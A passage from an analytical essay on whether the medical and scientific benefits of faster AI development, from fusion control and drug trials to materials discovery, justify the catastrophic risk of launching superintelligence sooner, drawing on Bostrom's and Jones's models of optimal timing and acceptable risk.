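In particle physics, better ideas might not be enough without new experimental data. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists confirmed it in 2012, after they had built a collider powerful enough to produce it. Amodei himself uses particle physics as an example of a field where intelligence can't make up for missing data, though it might help get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

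### A theorem about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the equations allow a fluid's speed to become infinite in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force pushing it is smooth. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force, according to Terence Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

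The agents took 88 hours to answer a question that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. But the answer doesn't immediately let anyone build anything. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the theorem describes a case in which the equations stop being a good model of the fluid. The case is extremely special, a shrinking vortex in which huge terms cancel almost exactly. Engineers already design aircraft using approximate solutions, which they check in wind tunnels. The proof doesn't give them a faster way to find those solutions or a reason to distrust them for ordinary flows. Its methods may be useful later, as often happens in mathematics.

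Some mathematical results, such as AI-discovered attacks on encryption, have immediate practical effects because using them takes only a computer. Most of the hoped-for benefits of physics also require other hardware.

### Fusion

Fusion reactors would produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The most common design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 100 million °C. The plasma moves and changes shape within thousandths of a second, so a controller has to keep adjusting the magnets.

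In 2022, Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers used AI to control the plasma in a real tokamak in Lausanne, and others have since done so in the United States, China, South Korea and Japan. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) demonstrates neural-network control of the plasma's shape on Britain's MAST Upgrade.

The newest work is meant to speed up planning. Before an experiment, engineers have to decide how the plasma should develop, simulate it, adjust the controller and try again, often many times. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a single controller that could handle a family of plans. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. An engineer specifies the current, density and shape the plasma should reach,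 and the controller adjusts the magnets and the fuel supply every millisecond.

The researchers tested the controller on 1,024 simulated plans. In 86 per cent, it got the plasma into the required "diverted" shape, where the magnetic field holds the plasma's edge off the chamber wall. In 58 per cent, it kept the plasma in that shape until the end of the 1.2-second run. Most failures came at high currents, where it lasted to the end in only 28 per cent of cases, compared with about 73 per cent at lower currents. The researchers suspect that many of the high-current plans are impossible without extra heating. If so, the overall success rate understates how well the controller works. Nobody has yet tried it on the real machine.

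Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to use simulation in a similar way. It is using DeepMind's plasma simulator to look for efficient ways to run SPARC, its demonstration reactor. When the two companies announced their partnership, Commonwealth planned to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Good simulations could save a lot of expensive time on the machine.

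But plasma control is only one of the obstacles to cheap fusion power. Engineers also need a way to breed tritium, a rare fuel, and walls that can survive years of radiation. Since a fusion plant would use very little fuel, the price of its electricity would depend mostly on what the plant cost to build and how much of the time it ran. Better control could help it run more of the time, but would do much less to lower the cost of building it.

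### Materials and automated laboratories

In materials science, AI has predicted far more materials than anyone has made or used. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to try making. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. When the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024, they found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful.

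Also in 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that the robots in its A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The software had often mistaken known materials, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for new ones in which each kind of atom has its own positions. The robots could make powders quickly, but identifying them still took human experts.

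Newer programs start from the property a user wants. MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates crystal structures intended to have that property. The researchers had one of its designs made, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and its stiffness was within 20 per cent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that other researchers had described the compound decades earlier and that it was in the program's training data. None of these three projects reported a material that anyone had put to practical use.

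*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely publicised 2024 preprint, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they had an AI tool. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

Automated laboratories may still work, and investors clearly think they can. IFP reports that start-ups such as Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI have raised significant capital for them. The US government is spending $30 million over three years on four testbeds for robotic science, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Laboratories like these could eventually ease the bottleneck that McCarty describes in biology. But making a compound is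 only the first step, because a battery material has to survive thousands of charges and a reactor wall years of radiation.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, now a year old, is the US government's official case for faster AI development. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Its director, Darío Gil, gave narrower targets in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), including quantum computers by 2028 that aren't prone to errors and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s.

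Doubling research productivity would be a huge achievement, but a much smaller one than Amodei predicts. If productivity grew steadily and doubled over ten years, scientists would make about 14 years' worth of progress in that time. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years' worth in biology.

In July 2026, after what FedScoop (2026) called "several delays and false starts", the Department of Energy demonstrated the Genesis Mission's computing platform. By November the programme had 297 projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, and a new supercomputer, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One of the newest projects will build a detailed computer model of SPARC, and another will use AI to run and design particle accelerators. These are resources rather than discoveries, which is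 roughly what one would expect after a year, and we can't tell from them whether research has become more productive.

A lack of funding and the work of preparing data are already holding the programme back. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), Gil said it was "limited by funding" and that preparing existing datasets for AI still required a huge amount of work. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for work related to the mission. The American Institute of Physics quotes a complaint that the administration had proposed cutting the department's science office by 7 per cent, on top of its cuts to research grants. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to *Genesis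 Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks it has too many goals. The government compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26. The department has since raised the number to 33. IFP also warns that some fields lack the data or instruments to benefit much from AI, and that promising inventions often fail for lack of money before they reach the market. Some of Genesis's goals, such as deploying more and better nuclear weapons, have little to do with welfare.

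Genesis is also a weaker argument for faster frontier AI than it appears. IFP notes that general language models won't be enough for Genesis's goals, many of which will need specially built models. Gil's complaints are about funding and data, and a more capable chatbot would not fix the funding problem. A government could pay for all of this while frontier companies slowed down.

### Less direct than medicine

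AI can speed up calculation far more than the building that has to follow it. Suppose a new kind of reactor takes one year to calculate and nine years to build and test. By Amdahl's law, AI that did the calculations instantly would still leave nine years of work, so development would go only 1.11 times as fast. Over a long series of such projects, delaying that AI by a year would lose about six weeks of progress at the pace without AI. A theorist who spends nine weeks out of ten calculating could work ten times as fast with the same AI, so the same delay would lose nine years of progress at the pace without AI.

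AI might also speed up the building. Better simulations could reduce the number of prototypes, and Barnett's general-purpose agents might run factories and construction sites. That would make delay considerably more harmful, but we can't tell from calculations like those in TheoPhysEval whether it will happen.

A good reason to give advances in physics less weight is that faster AI development often won't bring their benefits much sooner. If a country is waiting for magnets, permits and concrete, its fusion plant may open at nearly the same time whether AI arrives this year or next. A long wait is not in itself a reason to discount the benefits. If delaying AI by a year put off cheap fusion power from 2045 to 2046, people would lose a full year of it.

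Physics offers stronger evidence than biology of what AI can do, because no comparable test in biology has produced a score like 49 out of 50. But advances in physics would save lives more slowly and much less directly. The lung drug rentosertib improved some patients' breathing in a small trial, and no AI-designed material or AI-controlled reactor has done as much for anyone. The quickest way for physics to save lives is probably to give biologists better instruments and simulations. Any resulting drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, and anyone who has already counted them in the medical case shouldn't count them again here.

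## How long does a discovery take to reach patients?

A company that finds a promising molecule today will probably need more than ten years to turn it into an approved drug, and it will usually fail. Most of that time goes to testing the drug in people, which AI has changed much less than it has changed laboratory research.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before anyone takes a new drug, researchers test it on cells and animals to learn whether it is poisonous and what dose would be safe to try. Three phases of human trials come next, and then a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. The average times and pass rates below come from a study by BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, covering 2011 to 2020. The trial sizes come from the FDA's guide for patients.

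| Stage | What it examines | People | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug seems to work, and side effects | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Benefits and harms compared with a placebo or existing treatment | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | All the evidence | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

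These times add up to ten and a half years, but other estimates are shorter. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives seven years for human testing. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives seven to eight years for a drug to get through the FDA or its European counterpart.

The pass rates multiply to just under 8 per cent, so about twelve drugs fail for each one that succeeds. Companies must recover the cost of the failures from the successes. *From Data to Drugs* (Alucozai, Fondrie and Sperry) puts the average cost of a new drug at more than $2.5 billion, including abandoned trials.

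Even an approved drug may not reach the people who need it. A company has to manufacture it, and insurers or health services have to pay for it. In 2013 the FDA approved sofosbuvir, the basis of treatments that cure hepatitis C in more than nine in ten people who take them. By the end of 2022, according to the World Health Organization, only about a fifth of people with chronic hepatitis C had been cured.

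### Waiting for results

A trial that asks whether a drug helps people live longer has to continue until enough of them have died. Statisticians can estimate how many deaths it needs:

*D* ≈ 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the death rate among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive. A trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth needs about 630 deaths, while a trial of one that halves it needs about 65. If a tenth of the patients without the drug die each year, a one-year trial would need about 7,000 people for the weaker drug and 870 for the stronger one.

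This supports the optimists' best argument for expecting faster trials. Amodei thinks AI will produce drugs with larger effects, which smaller and cheaper trials could detect. One precedent is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that went from its first patient in 1998 to FDA approval in 2001, partly because nearly everyone who took an adequate dose in the early trials responded. Seven years is therefore an average, and some drugs can take much less time.

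But small trials are bad at finding rare harms. In the trial of 870 people, only 435 would take the drug. If it seriously harmed one person in a thousand, the chance that nobody in the trial would be harmed is about 65 per cent. Doctors might then give the drug to millions of people before anyone noticed the harm.

Enrolling more patients doesn't always shorten the wait either. A side effect that takes three years to appear won't show up in a one-year trial, however large, and neither will the benefits of a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later. A computer model might predict such effects, but researchers would still have to check its predictions against outcomes in real patients. Software chose each patient's targets for the Merck and Moderna cancer treatment, but the phase 3 trial began in 2023 and reported only in 2026, because doctors had to wait to see whose cancer came back.

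Trials also take a lot of organising. Bijan Salehizadeh, a health-care investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that phases 2 and 3 account for the biggest costs. He fears AI will help mainly with statistics and paperwork, rather than with negotiating with hundreds of sites and enrolling patients. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports a paperwork example from Anthropic, whose founders told investors that AI could cut the time needed to write a trial report "from months to minutes".

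### Eroom's law

Drug research became steadily less productive for decades, even as laboratory tools improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law spelled backwards, and proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on good old ones, many of which are now cheap.
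- Regulators raise their standards after each safety scandal and rarely lower them again.
- Companies responded to competition by adding staff and money, without much regard to what they got for it.
- Researchers put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against single targets, and too little in older methods that showed what a drug did to a whole animal or patient.

The decline may have stopped. Szalay, writing for the OECD, finds that the cost of each new approval had largely stabilised by the end of the 2010s, and attributes this partly to CRISPR and better predictions of drug safety.

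The fourth cause matters most for AI. If AI mainly produces more molecules, companies could repeat the same mistake on a larger scale. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory models predict results in patients can help more than testing ten times as many molecules. AI that improved these predictions would address the problem directly.

Some evidence suggests that it already does. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an essay in a newsletter that favours faster growth, describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI. The analysis put their overall success rate at about 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent historically. Few of these drugs can have finished phase 3, so the 10 per cent figure is probably in part a projection from earlier phases. Goldman also included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases,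 and those drugs are more likely to be safe.

### Changing the rules

Amodei argues that drug approval takes so long partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work or have serious safety problems. That assumption is accurate at today's failure rates. He expects AI to lower those rates, and to supply so many candidates that they "jam or overload" an unreformed system. He therefore wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer methods, so they can adopt them as soon as the methods work. He says he doesn't want "a crop of snake-oil drugs", and in the same essay he asks for stricter rules on AI models themselves.

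Some reforms would use simulations to choose doses and predict whether a drug is poisonous, which could replace some animal tests. But a model trained on past drugs may be least accurate for new kinds of drug, which AI is supposed to provide. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking TGN1412, an antibody that worked in an unusual way. Supporters of simulation can reply that animal tests missed the danger too, since monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose. Regulators could run simulations alongside the existing tests until the simulations had a good record. Even then, simulated toxicology would shorten the seven years only slightly, because most of that time is spent testing in people. Better dose selection could help more, by reducing the number of doses a trial has to compare. It is weakest for older and sicker patients, who often need different doses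 and seldom appear in the data.

Amodei also suggests synthetic control arms, which compare patients on a new drug with computer-generated or past patients instead of people randomly assigned to go without it. Trials would need fewer participants, but past patients may differ in ways the records don't show. In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave tens of thousands of women with breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow or stem cell transplants, largely because women who had this treatment seemed to live longer than earlier patients. Randomised trials later found no clear improvement in survival.

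Comparisons with past patients are safer when a disease has a predictable course and the treatment has a large effect. Babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy usually died or needed permanent ventilation by age two. The FDA approved a gene therapy for the disease in 2019 without a randomised control group, because treated babies clearly did better than past patients had.

Wider use of surrogate endpoints is the reform that could save the most time. These are early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that stand in for what patients care about, such as living longer. Amodei considers them particularly important for ageing and diseases like Alzheimer's, where the real outcome can take decades to appear. But a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint while harming the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated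 with sudden death. When researchers later ran a large randomised trial, more than twice as many people died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

HIV is the best example of a reliable surrogate. In the 1990s, regulators accepted a fall in the amount of virus in the blood as evidence that a drug worked, and longer follow-up confirmed that patients lived longer. But researchers have to measure both the early sign and the real outcome in the same people to learn whether a surrogate is that reliable. AI could search old data for promising surrogates, but the first effective drugs for a slowly progressing disease may still need a long trial.

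Some of the possible time savings have already happened in cancer, where regulators have long relied on surrogate endpoints. A study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* found that, over two decades, most approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals that used surrogate endpoints to extend a drug to new uses.

Amodei would go further and create more flexible routes to approval for drugs that work very well "out of the blue". The objection is that regulators would approve more drugs on thin evidence, and that patients have less reason to join a randomised trial once they can get a drug without one. He would reply that when regulators are too cautious, people die waiting for drugs that work. US regulators have already become less demanding. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined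 6,763 studies linked to new drugs and found that, from 2017, approvals most often rested on a single study. Kaplan warns that this may speed up access but weakens the evidence that drugs are safe and effective. Anyone proposing a faster route should therefore say who will run the later trials and what happens to a drug that fails them.

### What drug companies and doctors think

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, called the vision appealing but unlikely. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026), Ricks said that people still understand too little biology and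 that randomised human trials remain a key bottleneck. He expects steady, gradual progress.

Jeffrey Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such predictions as "complete BS". His evidence, reported in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, is that Vertex had about 50 AI firms analyse 10,000 compounds and none independently produced a viable drug. That is a fair reason to distrust AI firms' sales claims, but weak evidence about future systems. Leiden's other evidence arguably supports Amodei. In *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%*, Leiden (2026) contrasts Vertex's record with an industry average of 10 to 20 per cent and credits the difference to making fewer, better bets. If people can raise success rates that much by choosing well, AI that chose well could greatly help the rest of the industry.

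Doctors have raised objections that go beyond trials. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who sees "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything within five or ten years, and Catherine Young of Harvard, who points out that cancer is more than 200 distinct diseases. Huffington also argues that drugs can't cure illnesses caused by how people live. This is only partly right, because the newer obesity drugs change how people eat by reducing their appetite.

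Both sides have a financial interest, since Amodei was selling shares and established drug companies benefit if investors think their experience is hard to replace. But the sceptics are probably right about the date. If human testing takes seven years, a cure must enter trials by late 2029 to be approved before Amodei's decade ends. A few exceptional drugs could go faster, as imatinib did, but his prediction requires a great many to do so at once. The FDA would struggle to review them. It has more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

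Gradual progress can still be valuable. Newsroom America quotes Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, as saying that AI is "creeping into everything we are doing". He hopes to double the number of drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage trials, which would save many lives without eliminating any disease.

### How much of a delay reaches patients?

*Pass-through* is the share of a delay in AI progress that becomes a delay in treatments reaching patients. Long trials don't make it small, though people sometimes assume that a year's delay hardly matters if patients have to wait seven more years anyway.

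Suppose biologists would need five years to discover a treatment, AI would cut that to one, and trials take seven years either way. If the AI arrives at the start of 2027, patients get the treatment at the start of 2035. If it arrives a year later and nobody works on the problem in the meantime, they get it in 2036. The treatment is delayed by the full year because the trials take just as long.

In practice, biologists would probably keep working during 2027 and finish a fifth of the discovery. AI would then do the rest in just under ten months instead of a year. The treatment would be about ten months late, a pass-through of 80 per cent. A much longer AI delay would have a lower pass-through, because biologists would make the discovery unaided by 2032. If AI came ten years late, the treatment would be only four years late.

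The answer changes if trials are the bottleneck. Suppose hospitals and funding allow trials of only 50 drugs to start each year, and laboratories already have more candidates than that. If AI only adds candidates, the same number of trials will start whether it arrives this year or next, so pass-through is zero. But if AI also finds better candidates and doubles the success rate from 8 to 16 per cent, each year's 50 trials will lead to eight approved drugs instead of four. Starting enough trials to get 80 approved drugs would then take ten years with AI from the outset and ten and a half if AI came a year late, so half of the delay passes through.

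For a short delay, one formula covers all these cases except the one in which nobody works in the meantime:

pass-through = 1 − 1/*k*

where *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up progress at the bottleneck. Goldman's success rates of 10 and 6 per cent would make *k* about 1.7 and pass-through 40 per cent, if trial capacity were the only limit. However, existing AI produced that gain, so what matters for a pause is how much the next models would add.

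Which bottleneck applies probably depends on the disease. Biologists still don't know which mechanism to attack in most cases of Alzheimer's, so a lack of discoveries is holding back treatment, and a delay in AI could delay treatments by almost as long. More drug candidates would help much less where many companies are already testing similar cancer drugs on the same kinds of patient. Amodei warns that AI will jam an unreformed system, which also implies that delaying AI would delay treatments little until reform happens. Reform would save lives, but it would also increase the harm from delaying AI.

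### Saving lives at any pace of AI

Governments can speed up trials without speeding up AI. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a simple trial of Covid treatments that ran inside ordinary hospitals. It enrolled more than 11,000 patients and showed within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among people on ventilators by a third. The result came quickly in part because Covid kills within weeks. A cancer trial would take longer to produce results, but it could recruit patients in the same way.

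The US government is also trying to make trials faster. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began accepting applications for a pilot program that pairs drug companies with research institutions to start human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Later that month the health department launched an experimental project to cut the time and cost of trials themselves (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). Neither has had time to show results. When the government first set out its plans for early testing, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* that they would leave other avoidable delays in place while American trials lost ground to China.

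Wider access to existing medicines could save more people sooner than new discoveries. Pills for high blood pressure are cheap and have been available for decades, yet only about one in five people with the condition has it under control. The World Health Organization estimated in 2023 that treating people as effectively as the best-performing countries do could prevent 76 million deaths by 2050, or nearly 3 million a year. These patients need a diagnosis, a steady supply of pills and someone to check their blood pressure, none of which requires a new discovery or trial.

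Supporters of faster AI can correctly reply that governments could treat high blood pressure and speed up AI at the same time, and that people would still die if a cancer cure were delayed. But treating high blood pressure doesn't require anyone to accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

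## How much risk would the lives saved justify?

Delaying AI by a year is worth the lives lost only if it reduces the risk from AI enough, and a rough calculation illustrates how much that might be. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 170,000 people die every day, slightly more than Piper's figure. That makes 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. Among people now alive, a year's delay would then save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of universal death by about 0.75 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.25.

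AI is very unlikely to prevent every death at once. If it could prevent half of them, and a year's delay in AI held up treatments by six months, the delay would lose about 15.5 million lives. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.19 percentage points. That is about a fiftieth of a 10 per cent risk, but nearly a fifth of a 1 per cent risk.

The sum counts every death equally, which may make delay look worse than it is. Most people who die are old. Someone saved from cancer at 80 by a new drug may live another ten years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If each person saved gained ten years and each person killed in a catastrophe lost 40, the break-even point would fall to about 0.05 points. But if AI could stop ageing, an 80-year-old who died just before that happened would lose as much as anyone else. Bostrom's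 case for accepting large risks depends on that possibility.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. He reasons from a *person-affecting view*, on which an act's effects matter only for people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. He doesn't claim that this view covers all of ethics, and he leaves future generations for later work.

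His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would still die, mostly in accidents, but only after 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

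(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general version uses *hazard rates*. A hazard rate is the chance per year that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. When the hazard rate of death stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

- *m*₀ is the hazard rate of death without superintelligence, here 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year.
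- *m*₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. A year weighted in this way is a quality-adjusted life year, or *QALY*, which health economists use to compare treatments.

The fraction is the value of carrying on as we are divided by the value of a successful launch. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would be 33 per cent. In general, *L* extra years justify a risk of up to *L*/(40 + *L*), so five extra years would justify about 11 per cent.

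Readers easily mistake the 97 per cent for a recommendation. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy would go up. The figure also comes from comparing going ahead at once with never going ahead, which leaves out the option of waiting. In the invented example at the start, going ahead at once beat never going ahead but lost to waiting a year. Similarly, a patient may be right to prefer a dangerous operation today to no operation at all, but would do better to wait a month for a better surgeon.

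### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model adds that choice. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the old rate. If the launch comes after *T* years, the expected number of years a person has left is

*E* = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*T*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*T*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rT*)) / *m*₁

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. (A reduction of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105.) The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best wait is

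*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no wait at all if that number is negative.

The same logic applies as in the break-even calculation. Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 points, but 2.5 per cent of people die in that time, and four-fifths of them, or 2 per cent of the population, would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the best wait is only eight months. If progress were much slower, waiting would be pointless. If safety work removed 50 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait would be 2.6 years, but at 99 per cent it would be under ten months because the work would be done sooner. Long waits are best only if the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

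Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
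| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the years they could gain lie in the distant future. At 3 per cent, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about 22 per cent of a year today. An expected 1,400 years shrinks to the equivalent of 33, and an expected 40 years to 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk that would justify launching now rather than never falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. If life after the launch is much better, however, discounting can have the opposite effect, because people who discount the future want the better life to start soon.

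Diminishing returns to extra years of life also favour caution. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. Studies in health economics suggest that the returns diminish fairly slowly, with 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40. On that assumption the best wait is somewhat longer, but the launch still comes while the danger is very large. For the starting risks of 20 per cent and above in the table's last row, people would launch when the chance of killing everyone was between 18 and 21 per cent. If safety work halved the risk every year instead, they would launch at about 4 per cent.

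These waits are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people would die during them. It assumes a constant death rate, which must be 2.5 per cent a year for the average person to have 40 years left. The real rate is 0.75 per cent, the figure used in the break-even sum, because death rates start low and climb with age. Using 0.75 per cent in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait at a starting risk of 20 per cent from eight months to eleven years, or nearer ten if we allow for the present population growing older. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, launching at once is still best.

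Waiting too long also reduces life expectancy fairly little in this model. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model and calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, they would wait about eleven years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Someone who cares even slightly about anything beyond their own lifespan could reasonably accept that trade.

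### Get there fast, then pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety work once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, followed by a long slowdown as the easy problems run out. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. After that, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability is five years away, and until then safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Once the capability exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for another year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent from then on. The five years of early work remove 23 per cent of the risk, and the first 16 months with the real system remove 48 per cent of what is left. If the risk today is 20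 per cent, the best course is to pause for about nine months once the capability arrives. But if people could also choose how quickly to reach it, they would do better to follow Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by skipping the five years, getting there at once and pausing for the full 16 months. They would then launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

In the same scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, people should use all five years and then wait another 2.2.

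The case for a short pause depends almost entirely on the assumed timetable. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout his results, and those are exactly when the two fast stages end. If the burst of progress lasted five years, the best pause would often be much longer. If there were no burst, there would be no special reason to reach the capability quickly. Nobody has measured any of these rates. Amodei's observation that researchers can learn more from today's misbehaving models than from those of 2023 gives some support to the general idea, but it doesn't show whether the burst would last months or years.

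The motto also depends on people knowing when they have reached the harbour. AI has been improving step by step, and its developers disagree about how close superintelligence is. Someone who thinks today's systems are already close enough to study could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and want to slow down now. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any policy, and lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Haggstrom, who read the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

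### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from economic growth rather than medicine. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much *existential risk* a society should accept for it, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. (His models include only extinction.)

In his first model, people choose how many years to run an AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. They should keep running it until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. Here *g*/*δ* is 10. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so for them a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as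 they get richer, and once it reaches 10, further growth is no longer worth the risk.

When that point comes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

- With *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a total risk of 33 per cent.
- If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer. The total risk is then 4 per cent.

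The first result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, and even people with logarithmic utility should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

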